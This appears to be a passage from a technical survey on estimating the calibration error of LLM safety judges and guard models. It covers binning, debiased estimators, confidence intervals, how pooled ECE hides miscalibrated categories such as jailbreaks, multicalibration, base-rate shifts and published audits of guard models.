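L is a limit on how steeply accuracy can change with confidence. The term (1 + L)/B bounds the error that wide bins hide, and the square-root term bounds the sampling error. Their sum is smallest when B grows in proportion to n^(1/3), and it then shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1/3). With eight times as many verdicts, the best number of bins doubles and the bound on the error halves. The formula for equal-mass bins is longer but gives the same rates.

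The result shows how fast the number of bins should grow with sample size but gives little guidance on the actual number. With L = 1, the slope for a perfectly calibrated judge, and 1,000 verdicts, the bound is lowest at about 23 bins, where it equals 0.27. That is far larger than the errors anyone would want to measure, so the bin count that minimises the bound may not be the best one for the judge. The proof also requires the judge's probabilities to vary continuously, which verbalised confidence does not do, and the accuracy curve to have no jumps. Under those conditions, Futami and Fujisawa note, the rate at which the bound shrinks matches a known lower limit for estimating a curve from data. They add that binning can't take advantage of a smoother curve, whereas other methods sometimes can.

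Roelofs and colleagues measured the bias directly by building artificial classifiers whose true calibration error they could calculate. They started from ten published sets of outputs from four kinds of neural network on three image datasets. For each set, they fitted one curve to the distribution of confidence values and another to accuracy at each confidence level. Together, the two curves define a classifier. The researchers then drew 1,000 artificial test sets from each classifier at each sample size, computed ECE on all of them and compared the average with the true value.

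The artificial classifiers resemble guard models in that their confidence is concentrated near 1, with a mean of about 0.98 in one of the fits. But the reported figures use the root-mean-square gap, which gives large gaps more weight than the average absolute gap in the usual ECE, so they do not carry over exactly.

The bias in estimated ECE was largest for perfectly calibrated classifiers and generally fell as the true error grew. With 5,000 samples, the equal-width ECE of a perfect classifier could still be off by 0.02. With 200 samples, an estimated ECE of 0.12 could correspond to a true error of 0.05 or 0.08, depending on how the confidence values were spread. Two judges with the same ECE on the same small test set may therefore differ in true calibration because one gives more extreme probabilities.

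The number of bins with the lowest bias grew with sample size, as the theory predicts. Equal-mass bins had less bias than equal-width bins for every binned measure in the comparison. The difference was greatest where confidence was most skewed. Equal-width bins then leave only a few samples in each of the lower bins, so the accuracy measured there is mostly chance.

In a separate simulation, Roelofs and colleagues measured how many samples a test needs to detect miscalibration if it may wrongly flag a perfectly calibrated classifier 5% of the time. Detecting an error of 0.02 took more than 10,000 samples. With fewer than 500, the test reliably detected only errors above 0.10. These classifiers had confidence values spread evenly from 0 to 1, where chance variation is large (s is about 0.41, compared with 0.14 at a confidence of 0.98). A judge with mostly high confidence might need fewer verdicts,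 though probably still thousands to detect an error of 0.02.

Their rule for choosing the number of bins, which they call ECE-sweep, relies on the idea that accuracy should not fall as confidence rises:

1. Sort the verdicts by confidence and split them into two equal-mass bins.
2. Check that accuracy rises, or at least does not fall, from each bin to the next.
3. If it does, repeat with one more bin.
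4. At the first violation, go back to the previous number of bins and compute ECE with that.

ECE-sweep treats a drop in accuracy between neighbouring bins as a sign that the bins have become too small. On the fitted classifiers, the average size of its bias was 31% lower than that of the debiased estimator, a correction for chance that the researchers ran with 15 equal-mass bins. When they used each estimator to choose among three methods for correcting a classifier's confidence, the standard ECE led to the best method for three of the ten classifiers, and ECE-sweep for seven.

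ECE-sweep has a weakness with well-calibrated models. For a perfectly calibrated simulated classifier, the best number of bins was four or fewer, but ECE-sweep tended to use too many, and the debiased estimator did better. ECE-sweep would also fail on a judge whose accuracy falls as its confidence rises, like the three Qwen3.5 models that Qi and colleagues tested on fact-checking. Even two bins would violate the condition, so the rule would fall back to a single bin and report only the overall signed gap. For a safety judge, it is worth checking the reliability diagram before assuming that a drop in accuracy is noise.

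Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers*, suggest cross-validation instead, which does not assume a rising curve. They show that computing ECE amounts to fitting a curve to the test labels. The curve has one segment per bin, each parallel to the diagonal, and the data determine only the height of each segment. Using too many bins therefore overfits the test labels. For each candidate number of bins, an analyst fits the heights on one part of the test set, measures the squared error on the rest, and repeats this with the parts rotated. The analyst then keeps the number with the lowest error. In their illustration with 3,000 synthetic predictions, this gave 14 bins. The cube root of 3,000 is also about 14, but one example isn't enough to tell whether the match is a coincidence.

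### Separating error from noise

The most direct check is to simulate a perfectly calibrated judge with the same confidence values as the real one. The analyst keeps every confidence c from the test set, randomly marks each verdict right with probability c, and computes ECE with the same bins. After a thousand repetitions, the average simulated ECE is the noise floor, and the share of simulated values at or above the real judge's ECE is a p-value. For ECE on unsafe probability u, the analyst instead marks each item harmful with probability u. The simulation takes seconds on a laptop. It needs no normal approximation, so it works for confidence near 1, rounded confidence and nearly empty bins.

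For the example judge, such a simulation would give an average ECE of about 0.016 and exceed roughly 0.025 one time in twenty, so the judge's ECE of 0.049 is not noise. Lane describes a more general version, consistency resampling, which draws the labels from an estimated accuracy curve instead of assuming perfect calibration. He also warns that, with enough data, any real classifier will fail a test of perfect calibration. A small p-value shows that there is calibration error, but the analyst still has to estimate its size.

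**Debiased estimators.** These aim to estimate the error with the effect of chance removed. The correction is simplest for squared gaps. If the true gap in a bin is g and chance adds a random amount with mean zero and variance v, the average squared gap is g² + v. The data supply an estimate of v, so an analyst can subtract it. Kumar and colleagues took this estimator from meteorology and analysed how much data it needs:

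Σ w × [(accuracy − confidence)² − accuracy × (1 − accuracy)/(m − 1)]

The sum runs over the bins, where w is a bin's share of the verdicts and m is its number of verdicts. For the example judge, the corrections total 0.00092 and reduce the sum from 0.00257 to 0.00166. The root-mean-square gap, which is the square root of the sum, falls from 0.051 to 0.041. The corrected sum can be negative when a judge is close to calibrated, and an analyst should then read it as no detectable error.

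Kumar and colleagues prove that, to get within 50% of the squared error, the uncorrected estimator needs a sample size roughly proportional to the number of bins, B, while the debiased estimator needs one roughly proportional to √B. The proof assumes that every bin receives at least half of an equal share of the verdicts, which equal-mass bins are designed to ensure and equal-width bins often don't. In their experiment on 7,000 images, the correction helped most with 100 bins or small samples, and the results with ten bins were less clear. The debiased estimator still misses gaps between confidence and accuracy that cancel out within a bin, because it estimates the binned error rather than the true error.

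ECE itself uses absolute gaps, for which no such simple formula exists, so Kumar and colleagues propose a simulation. For each bin, they draw a new accuracy from a normal distribution centred on the observed accuracy, with the variance expected from the bin's size. They average the ECE over many such draws, treat the excess over the observed ECE as bias, and subtract it from the observed ECE. For the example judge, the average would be about 0.054, which is 0.005 above the observed ECE, so the corrected ECE is 0.044.

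This version of the correction has no guarantee, and it removes only part of the noise for a well-calibrated judge. The draws add sampling noise to observed accuracies that already contain it, so for a perfectly calibrated judge the simulated gaps have twice the variance of the observed ones. The average simulated ECE is then √2 times the noise floor, and subtracting its excess over the observed ECE removes only 41% of the floor on average. With 50 verdicts at 0.75 confidence and eight bins, the corrected ECE of a perfectly calibrated judge would still average about 0.08.

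*A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) provides a confidence interval for the square of this error. The method can be applied to a two-label judge.

1. Record each verdict's error, which is 1 − c if the verdict is right and −c if it is wrong.
2. Sort the verdicts into equal-width bins. In each bin with at least two verdicts, multiply the errors of every pair of different verdicts and average the products. Weight these averages by the bins' shares of the verdicts and add them up.
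3. Estimate how much this sum would vary between test sets.
4. Build an interval around the sum, adjust its lower end so that it does not go below zero, and include zero only if a perfectly calibrated judge could plausibly have produced a sum this small.

Using pairs removes the bias because the product of two independent verdicts' chance errors averages zero. If all verdicts in a bin share the same confidence, the result equals the debiased estimator of Kumar and colleagues. The last step treats zero separately because the sum's scatter shrinks in proportion to √B/n for a calibrated judge but only 1/√n for a miscalibrated one. Taking the square roots of the interval's endpoints gives an interval for the root-mean-square gap.

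The theory requires independent test items that the judge did not see in training, an accuracy curve without jumps, and confidence values that cover the whole possible range, so that every bin fills up as the sample grows. A guard model that gives nearly all its verdicts a confidence above 0.99 comes close to violating the range requirement. The number of bins must also grow with the sample size n, faster than n^(1/4) but more slowly than n if the accuracy curve has a bounded slope. In simulations with 100 samples and 20 bins, the 90% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time, even when confidence was skewed. With only ten bins and skewed confidence, they contained it less often than that.

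Sun and colleagues also tried the method on four open language models that answered 100 multiple-choice questions on business ethics and stated their confidence in words. The ordinary 20-bin ECEs were 0.373 for Llama-2-7b-chat, 0.139 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 0.090 for Qwen-3-8B and 0.072 for Qwen-3-14B. Only Llama-2-7b-chat was significantly miscalibrated. An ECE of 0.139 would look high in most papers, but with 100 questions the data could not rule out perfect calibration. This doesn't show that the model was perfectly calibrated, because simulations by Roelofs and colleagues suggest that 100 samples are too few to detect even a fairly large error reliably.

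Many papers use the bootstrap to get their error bars, drawing n verdicts from the test set with replacement, recomputing ECE and repeating. The interval is the range that contains the middle 90% or 95% of the values. This works well for accuracy but badly for ECE, because resampling adds more noise to the noise already in the data. For a perfectly calibrated judge, the resampled ECEs centre on about √2 times the noise floor. With 50 verdicts at 0.75 and eight bins, that is 0.20, while the original ECE averages 0.14 and the true ECE is zero. Since ECE is never negative and almost never exactly zero, the interval almost always excludes zero and so can't be used to test calibration.

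In Sun and colleagues' simulations with 100 samples, bootstrap intervals contained the true value much less often than the nominal 90% when the true error was small. The bootstrap also disagreed with their own method about a real model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, whose estimated error was 0.045. The bootstrap interval of 0.030 to 0.113 suggests miscalibration, but their interval of 0 to 0.083 includes zero. The bootstrap is safer for a judge whose gaps between confidence and accuracy are large compared with their standard errors, but an analyst who already knew the gaps were that large would have little need for an interval.

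### Measures without bins

Several proposals avoid bins. Kängsepp and colleagues point out that any method for correcting confidence can also measure calibration. The analyst fits a smooth curve of accuracy against confidence on the test set, then averages the distance between the curve and the diagonal. A logistic curve has only two parameters, so it is much less sensitive to noise than eight or fifteen separate bins. Kängsepp and colleagues report that such fitted curves were usually closer to the true accuracy curve than binned diagrams were. The drawback is that the analyst must assume a shape for the curve. If a judge is well calibrated up to 0.99 and then suddenly overconfident, a two-parameter curve will spread that error over the whole range or miss it.

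Kernel methods make a weaker assumption. They estimate accuracy at each confidence from nearby verdicts, giving closer ones more weight, so the estimate doesn't depend on where bin edges fall. The analyst still has to choose how wide a range counts as nearby, which involves the same trade-off as choosing the number of bins. Roelofs and colleagues tested one such estimator with its recommended width. It had the lowest bias of the estimators they compared when the classifier was perfectly calibrated, but by far the highest on classifiers fitted to real outputs. The low bias in the first case doesn't help an analyst who doesn't know in advance whether a judge is calibrated.

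Cumulative measures need neither a width nor a curve. Gupta and colleagues proposed one in 2020 based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard way to compare two distributions. The analyst sorts the verdicts by confidence, keeps a running total of confidence minus correctness, divides it by n and takes the largest absolute value. For a perfectly calibrated judge with 50 verdicts at 0.75, this measure averages less than 0.08 by chance alone, compared with 0.14 for an eight-bin ECE. However, errors of opposite sign at different confidence levels partly cancel in the running total. For the example judge, the measure is 0.045, the same as the signed gap.

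The true calibration error can jump when confidence values change only slightly, and no estimator can fix this. A judge that gives every verdict a confidence of 0.75 and is right 75% of the time has a true error of zero. If the confidence of its right verdicts rises to 0.751 and that of its wrong verdicts falls to 0.749, the true error jumps to about 0.37, because every verdict at 0.751 is right and every verdict at 0.749 is wrong. ECE with ordinary bins stays close to zero.

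Sun and colleagues cite a 2023 proposal by Błasiok and colleagues that removes the jump. The proposal defines miscalibration as the distance to the nearest calibrated predictor, which is the smallest average change in probability that would make the judge calibrated. In this case, the distance is at most 0.001. The smooth calibration error is a closely related measure. Each verdict gets a weight between −1 and 1, and the weights of two verdicts may differ by no more than their confidence values do. The smooth calibration error is the largest average of weight × (correctness − confidence) that such weights can produce. If the weights could change freely from one confidence value to the next, the same calculation would give the true calibration error.

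These smooth measures are stable and need no bins, but they suit guard models poorly. The weights can differ by at most 0.01 between confidences of 0.99 and 1.0, so if a judge were underconfident at 0.99 and overconfident at 0.9999, the two errors would almost entirely cancel, as they would in a single bin. An analyst interested in that range could apply the same measure to the logits, where the two confidences are far apart.

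The calibrated size ratio of Martin-Maroto and colleagues is most sensitive in that range. It has no bin count to choose and no noise floor, because a calibrated judge's expected ratio is exactly 1 at any sample size. In the bin with half its verdicts at 0.92 and half at 0.99, the ECE gap is zero but the ratio is 2.5. A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee calibration, however, because too many mistakes at one confidence level can offset too few at another.

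The ratio's drawback is its high variance. For a calibrated judge, its standard deviation is the square root of the average of c/(1 − c), divided by √n. This is 0.18 for the example judge, so its ratio of 2.6 is about nine standard deviations above 1 and is certainly not due to chance. But if a judge gave 1,000 verdicts, all with confidence 0.999, the standard deviation would be 1, and a ratio of 2 would be only weak evidence of miscalibration. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 would take about 100,000 labelled verdicts.

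## How a pooled figure can hide a miscalibrated category

Even with enough verdicts to make noise negligible, an ECE pooled over all categories can be low when one category has a large calibration error. Pooled ECE weights each category by its number of verdicts, so a rare category has little influence. Errors of opposite sign in different categories can also cancel, as they do inside a wide bin.

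### An example with 10,000 verdicts

Suppose a judge gives 9,800 verdicts on ordinary items, all at a confidence of 0.96, and 200 on jailbreaks, all at 0.95.

| Category | Verdicts | Mean confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary items | 9,800 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Jailbreaks | 200 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| All | 10,000 | 0.9598 | 0.9528 | 0.007 |

With 10 or 15 equal-width bins, all the verdicts fall into the top bin. The judge is right 9,528 times, an accuracy of 95.3%, and its pooled ECE is 0.7%, far below the 10% above which Liu and colleagues consider calibration poor. But on jailbreaks, which are 2% of its verdicts, the judge made 80 mistakes when its confidence implied 10. Those 80 are 17% of all its mistakes.

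Finer bins would not help, because ECE weights the jailbreaks' error by their small share of the items. If a bin edge separated 0.95 from 0.96, the ordinary items would add nothing to ECE and the jailbreaks would add 0.02 × 0.35 = 0.007, the same total as before.

If the judge's confidence on ordinary items falls from 0.96 to 0.95 and every label stays the same, the judge becomes underconfident by one point on those 9,800 items and stays just as overconfident on the jailbreaks. Its calibration is worse, but its pooled ECE drops from 0.7% to 0.28%. This happens because the ordinary items now have 98 more correct verdicts than their confidence implies and the jailbreaks have 70 fewer, which leaves a net difference of 28 in 10,000. A developer who chose between the two versions by pooled ECE would therefore choose the worse-calibrated one. If confidence on ordinary items were about 0.953, the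 two errors would cancel and pooled ECE would be zero.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), a paper on judges that compare pairs of answers, proves that this can happen with a group of any size up to half the population. For a group that makes up a share w of the population, and any number ρ up to w/2, the proof constructs a population on which a predictor is perfectly calibrated overall but off by ρ/w within the group. With w = 0.02 and ρ = 0.007, the error in the group is 0.35, the same as for the jailbreaks. For a fixed ρ, the error grows as the group gets rarer. It stops at 0.5 only because the predictor in the proof always outputs 0.5.

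### The pooling inequality

The example follows from a general rule. Let category k have n_k of the N verdicts. For each bin b, let D_kb be the sum of confidence minus correctness over the category's verdicts in that bin, where correctness is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Then

ECE of category k = (1/n_k) × Σ_b |D_kb|

pooled ECE = (1/N) × Σ_b |Σ_k D_kb|

The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so

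pooled ECE ≤ (1/N) × Σ_b Σ_k |D_kb| = Σ_k (n_k/N) × ECE of category k

If all categories use the same bins, pooled ECE therefore never exceeds the average of the category ECEs, weighted by category share. The two are equal when no bin contains both an overconfident and an underconfident category, as in the first version of the example, where both are 0.007. In the second version, the weighted average is 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.35 = 0.0168, six times the pooled ECE.

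If all categories but one are calibrated in every bin, their D_kb values are zero, and pooled ECE equals the remaining category's share of the verdicts times its own ECE. Since ECE can't exceed 1, a category with 2% of the verdicts can add at most 0.02 to the pooled figure, even if the judge is certain and wrong on every one of them.

The inequality makes a high pooled ECE more informative than a low one. If pooled ECE is 0.15, at least one category must have an ECE of 0.15 or more, because an average can't exceed its largest member. But a small category could have almost any ECE even when pooled ECE is 0.01.

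The condition about shared bins matters in practice because equal-mass binning usually gives each category different bin edges. If each category's verdicts all go into one bin, for example, overconfidence at some confidence scores can cancel underconfidence at others, so every category can have an ECE of zero while a pooled ECE with several bins is positive. To compare the two figures, an analyst should fix the edges on the pooled data and use them for every category.

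*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) reports both the pooled ECE and the average of the per-benchmark ECEs for six general chat models on seven safety benchmarks of about 200 items each. OLMo-2-7B had a pooled ECE of 0.127 and an average of 0.172, and the average was also higher than the pooled figure for the other five models. Part of this gap is due to chance, because ECE has a higher noise floor on a 200-item benchmark than on the full set of 1,400. For this reason, Hu made pooled ECE the primary measure.

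A standard reliability diagram can hide a miscalibrated category, just as pooled ECE can. Lane describes a variant called a grouping diagram, which splits the verdicts in each bin into two groups by features of the input and plots each group's accuracy. It picks the split that makes the two accuracies differ most, so it can reveal errors that cancel even if nobody has named the categories in advance. The method requires access to the inputs' features, and a search for the largest difference will also find some differences due to chance.

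Reporting the worst group instead of an average also keeps a small category visible. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* uses a measure of this kind. For each group, the analyst keeps a running total of the errors, as in the cumulative measure of Gupta and colleagues, and divides the range of this total by the variation that chance would produce in a calibrated judge. The result for the whole test is the largest of these ratios. For confidence in the first version of the example, the ratio is about 3.6 for all 10,000 verdicts together and about 23 for the 200 jailbreaks. The paper treats a ratio above 4.71 as strong evidence of miscalibration, so the jailbreaks far exceed the threshold but the pooled data do not reach it. For an error this large, 200 verdicts are more than enough to provide that evidence. But a very large group can exceed 4.71 even when its error is too small to matter, so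 a report needs to include the size of the error as well as the ratio.

### Calibration within groups and multicalibration

Researchers in algorithmic fairness studied this problem before safety judges existed, in tools such as those that estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) defines calibration within groups as the condition that, for each group and each bin, the share of the group's members in the bin who truly have the property equals the bin's score. For a safety judge, this means that 30% of the jailbreaks given an unsafe probability of 0.3 are harmful, and so are 30% of the ordinary items with that score. If the condition fails, the same score can mean different things in different categories, which gives an operator who knows the category a reason to treat the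 items differently.

A predictor can be calibrated on a few broad groups and still be miscalibrated within them. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme case in which half the members of a group are certain to have a property, the other half are certain not to, and the predictor gives everyone 0.5. The predictor is perfectly calibrated on the group but wrong by 0.5 on each half. If an available feature distinguishes the halves, the predictor has failed to use it.

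One remedy is multicalibration, which requires a predictor to be calibrated on every group in a chosen collection at the same time. The formal definition allows a small tolerance α. A predictor is α-calibrated on a group if, after setting aside at most a fraction α of the group's members, the average true probability among the remaining members with score v is within α of v, for every v. It is α-multicalibrated on a collection if it is α-calibrated on every group in the collection.

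The groups may overlap, which suits safety data. A cybercrime request that PAIR has rewritten belongs to the cybercrime category, the PAIR attack category and their intersection. Calibration on the first two does not imply calibration on the third. Suppose a judge gives 400 verdicts at a confidence of 0.90, with 100 in each cell of this table, which lists its accuracy.

| | PAIR | GCG | Both attacks |
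|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Violence | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Both topics | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The measured calibration error would be zero if reported by harm topic alone or by attack method alone, but the judge is off by 0.10 in every combination of topic and method.

The number of groups grows quickly when intersections are included. Suppose a test set covers ten harm topics, five attack methods and four response models. An analyst can define a group by choosing either one value or all values for each of the three, which gives 11 × 6 × 5, or 330 groups, including the whole test set. In a test set of 10,000 verdicts, the 200 groups limited to one topic, one method and one model would hold an average of 50 verdicts each. If the analyst tested all 330 groups for miscalibration at the 5% level, a perfectly calibrated judge would fail about 16 tests by chance.

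Requiring calibration on every possible subset would amount to requiring perfect predictions. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore require it only for groups that are large enough and that a simple rule can pick out from the data, such as a combination of four attributes. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) adds groups based on a model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before its answer.

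To make a predictor multicalibrated, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use an algorithm that looks for a group and a score at which the predictions are off, shifts those predictions, and repeats until it finds no more such errors. They prove that the number of labelled items it needs is at most proportional to

log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5)

where γ is the share of the smallest group. Adding groups is cheap, because going from ten groups to 1,000 only triples the bound. Rare groups cost more, with a drop in the smallest share from 20% to 2% multiplying it by 32. Halving the tolerance multiplies it by 45. These are upper bounds on what the algorithm needs in the worst case, so they show how the cost grows better than they predict it for a particular judge.

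Checking a judge's calibration takes less data than correcting it, but every category still needs its own labeled items. If jailbreaks are 2% of traffic, an analyst sampling at random has to label about 50,000 items to get 1,000 jailbreaks.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* states that its guarantees weaken for rare groups, where errors are also harder to estimate. It corrected judges on five sets of paired answers and grouped the pairs by the order in which the judge saw them. After the correction, the largest group error was 2.8% on a set of about 73,900 pairs and 13.4% on a set of 709. The sets also differ in content, and chance inflates the measured error on the small one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having less data to learn from.

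### Why the true label is not a category

All of these groups are defined by the input or by what a model wrote about it. None can depend on the true label, because sorting items by true label makes a calibrated judge look miscalibrated.

If a judge gives 100 items an unsafe probability of 0.2 and 20 of them are harmful, it is calibrated on those items. Among the 20 harmful items, the average unsafe probability is 0.2 and the harmful share is 1, so the gap is 0.8. Among the 80 harmless items, the harmful share is 0, so the gap is 0.2. ECE on confidence gives the same two gaps, because the judge labels all 100 items safe at a confidence of 0.8 and is wrong on every harmful item and right on every harmless one. Better calibration could not remove these gaps, which would disappear only if the judge gave every harmful item a probability of 1 and every harmless item a probability of 0.

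Class-conditional ECE is ECE computed separately on truly harmful and truly harmless items. Every bin of harmful items has a harmful share of 1, so ECE on unsafe probability is 1 minus their average unsafe probability, whatever the bins. For harmless items the share is 0, and the ECE is their average unsafe probability. These numbers are useful for seeing whether a judge leans towards "safe" or "unsafe", but they do not measure its calibration.

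In Hu's results, Llama-3.1-8B's confidence had an ECE of 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones. Hu calls the model nearly perfectly calibrated on harmful items, but it also labelled 85% of harmless items unsafe. A judge that flags almost everything with high confidence will be right about almost every harmful item, so the low ECE reflects the model's tendency to flag and is not evidence that its probabilities are reliable. OLMo-2-7B, which missed 54% of harmful items, showed the opposite pattern, with an ECE of 0.310 on harmful items and 0.063 on harmless ones.

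Forecasters have studied the same mistake. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) points out that the public tends to judge forecasts only after a disaster, which rewards anyone who always predicts one. In a simulation with 10,000 observations, the paper compared the best possible forecast with one that added 2.5 to it every time. Over all observations, the average absolute error was 0.64 for the best forecast and 2.51 for the exaggerated one. On roughly the highest 5% of observations, the exaggerated forecast had the lower error, 1.16 against 1.35. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) finds that even separating pairs of forecasts and outcomes by outcome biases the evaluation.

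Lerch and colleagues explain the bias with a framework that Murphy and Winkler published in 1987. An analyst can split the joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes by forecast, which shows whether the forecasts are calibrated, or by outcome, which shows how well the forecasts separate the outcomes. A judge can separate the outcomes perfectly and still be badly calibrated.

An analyst who wants to know the direction of a judge's errors can split the results by the judge's verdict, which avoids the bias that comes from grouping by the true label. If "unsafe" verdicts at a confidence of 0.8 are right 60% of the time and "safe" verdicts at the same confidence are right 95% of the time, the judge flags too much.

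Comparing class-conditional figures between categories can also mislead, because the figures depend on how common the class is in each category. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives a 0.8 chance of rain for each of ten days in one city and 0.2 in another. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, so both sets of forecasts are calibrated. On the dry days, though, the forecasts are off by 0.8 in the first city and 0.2 in the second. Similarly, a calibrated judge can have a high class-conditional ECE on a category's harmful items simply because few of the category's items are harmful.

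Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this conflict is almost unavoidable. If a score is calibrated within two groups, gives harmful items the same average in both, and gives harmless items the same average in both, then either the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. They also show that the three conditions can hold approximately only when one of those two cases nearly holds. A developer who tries to equalise class-conditional ECE across categories with different base rates will therefore have to give up calibration in at least one of them.

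### Test sets that contain only harmful items

Many jailbreak sets consist entirely of harmful requests, so any ECE on them is a class-conditional ECE. If a judge is overconfident in every bin, the figure works out as

ECE on confidence = miss rate − (1 − mean confidence)

If the 200 jailbreaks in the 10,000-verdict example were all harmful, the judge's accuracy of 0.60 would mean a miss rate of 0.40, and its ECE of 0.35 would be 0.05 below that rate. For a judge with a mean confidence of 0.98, the gap would be 0.02. A judge that labelled every input unsafe with a confidence of 1 would have an ECE of zero on the same set.

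Liu and colleagues tested guard models on the harmful requests in HarmBench, a red-teaming benchmark, and found an ECE of 68.1% for Llama Guard and 8.8% for Llama Guard 3. If Llama Guard was overconfident in every bin, it must have missed at least 68% of the requests. The miss rate would express this serious failure more directly than ECE does. Llama Guard 3's lower ECE doesn't show that its probabilities are calibrated on requests of this kind.

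A harmful-only test set can still represent a category fairly if nearly every input in that category is also harmful in deployment. A calibrated judge should then give its items unsafe probabilities near 1. This may hold for prompts with a GCG suffix, since ordinary users have little reason to append a string of optimised tokens. It is less likely to hold for role-play or unusual formatting, which people also use for harmless requests. To measure calibration in those categories, a test set needs harmless prompts written in the same style.

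### What a score means at a different base rate

A test set can contain both harmful and harmless items but in different proportions from deployment. Safety-Flag has about equal numbers of each, so that a judge can't do well by flagging everything. In deployment, harmful items may be much rarer, and the same judge score then implies a lower chance of harm.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Let π be the base rate in the test set and π′ the base rate in deployment, and write probabilities as odds, meaning p / (1 − p). If harmful items in deployment resemble those in the test set, and harmless items do too, then

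odds of harm in deployment = odds of harm in the test set × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

If a judge's unsafe probability of 0.80 is calibrated on a test set where half the items are harmful, the odds of harm are 4 to 1. At a base rate of 5%, the prior odds drop from 1 to 5/95, or 0.053, so the odds of harm drop to 4 × 0.053 = 0.21, a probability of about 17%.

| Calibrated score on a half-harmful set | Chance of harm at a 5% base rate | Chance of harm at a 1% base rate |
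|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5% | 1% |
| 0.80 | 17% | 4% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 16% |
| 0.99 | 84% | 50% |

An operator who wants to block everything with at least a 10% chance of harm could set the threshold on the judge's unsafe probability at 0.10 for traffic like the test set. For traffic with a base rate of 5%, the equivalent threshold is 0.68.

This shift can leave ECE on confidence unchanged. Suppose a judge gives only two unsafe probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2. On a test set with 500 harmful and 500 harmless items, it gives 0.8 to 400 of the harmful items and 100 of the harmless ones, and 0.2 to the rest, so it is perfectly calibrated. In deployment, 500 of 10,000 items are harmful, and the judge's error rates on harmful and harmless items stay the same. It now gives 0.8 to 400 harmful and 1,900 harmless items, so only 17% of its "unsafe" verdicts are right, compared with 99% of its "safe" ones. Its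 confidence is still 0.8 on every item and its overall accuracy is still 80%, so its ECE on confidence is still zero, but its ECE on unsafe probability has risen from zero to 0.29.

Miss and false-alarm rates carry over to a new base rate under the same assumption, because the miss rate is computed only on harmful items and the false-alarm rate only on harmless ones. Hu uses them to estimate each model's weighted error at base rates from 1% to 50%. If misses and false alarms are weighted equally, OLMo-2-7B has the lowest weighted error at base rates of 10% and below, and Qwen2.5-32B has the lowest at 25% and above. The ECEs in Safety-Flag are not adjusted for base rate, so they describe calibration on a mix that is half harmful.

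The assumption behind the formula fails if harmful requests in deployment are subtler than those in the test set. The judge will score them lower, and changing the base rate will not correct for that. An analyst then needs labelled items from the deployment.

### Oversampling a category and oversampling harm

Test sets often contain a larger share of items from rare categories than real traffic does, because estimating calibration in each category takes many verdicts. The effect on ECE depends on how the designers picked the extra items.

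If the extra jailbreaks in a test set are drawn at random from all jailbreak-style inputs, the mix of harmful and harmless items within the category stays the same. The category's ECE is then a fair estimate with less noise, and only the pooled figure needs correcting. A test set with 5,000 ordinary items and 5,000 jailbreaks would give the example judge a pooled ECE of 0.175. Weighting each verdict by its category's share of traffic divided by that category's share of the test set brings the pooled ECE back to 0.007.

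If they instead add only harmful jailbreaks, the category's own base rate rises. A score of 0.80 then corresponds to a higher rate of harm in the test set than in the category's traffic, so even the category's ECE is wrong. Weighting can correct this too, with a weight of π′/π for each harmful item and (1 − π′)/(1 − π) for each harmless one, where π is the category's base rate in the test set and π′ is its base rate in traffic. Estimating π′ requires a random, labelled sample of the category's traffic. Weighting can't correct a set that contains only harmful items, because it has no harmless items to weight.

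### When a pooled figure is enough

A pooled ECE uses every verdict, so it has the lowest noise, and with the right sampling it describes the judge's average performance on actual traffic. It suits decisions that depend only on totals. For example, an operator using the example judge's confidence to estimate how many of its 10,000 verdicts are wrong would predict 402, while the true number is 472. That may be close enough for planning the size of a review team.

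Such a prediction is reliable only while the mix of categories stays the same. If jailbreaks rose from 2% of the verdicts to 20%, the example judge's pooled ECE would rise from 0.7% to 7%, even if it treated each input exactly as before. Attackers choose their methods, and one who finds that a judge is wrong on 40% of a certain kind of jailbreak will send more of that kind.

A pooled figure is also enough when the categories have similar signed gaps at each confidence level. The pooled figure doesn't show whether they do, so the analyst has to measure each category separately at least once.

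## How well calibrated safety judges are on standard test sets

Most published ECE figures for safety judges come from two audits. Liu and colleagues tested guard models in 2024, and Hu tested general chat models and guard models on the same items in 2026. Both report results for each test set, so readers can check whether a judge does badly in a category despite a good average.

### Nine guard models on public test sets

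The first broad audit, by Liu and colleagues in 2024, covered nine open-weight guard models with 7 to 13 billion parameters: three versions of Meta's Llama Guard, two of NVIDIA's Aegis, WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI, MD-Judge from Shanghai AI Lab, and HarmBench's two classifiers, fine-tuned from Llama 2 and Mistral. Six judge both prompts and responses, and the other three judge only responses. The audit used twelve public test sets: one of jailbreaks and eleven standard sets, seven of prompts and four of responses. The standard sets have between 100 and 2,853 items each. Liu and colleagues measured confidence as the renormalised probability of the label token and computed ECE with 15 equal-width bins.

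The table gives each model's average ECE. The middle column shows the average recalculated from the published figures without two test sets that have no harmless prompts.

| Guard model | All seven prompt sets | Five mixed prompt sets | Four response sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 18.1% | 18.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 19.2% | 24.0% |
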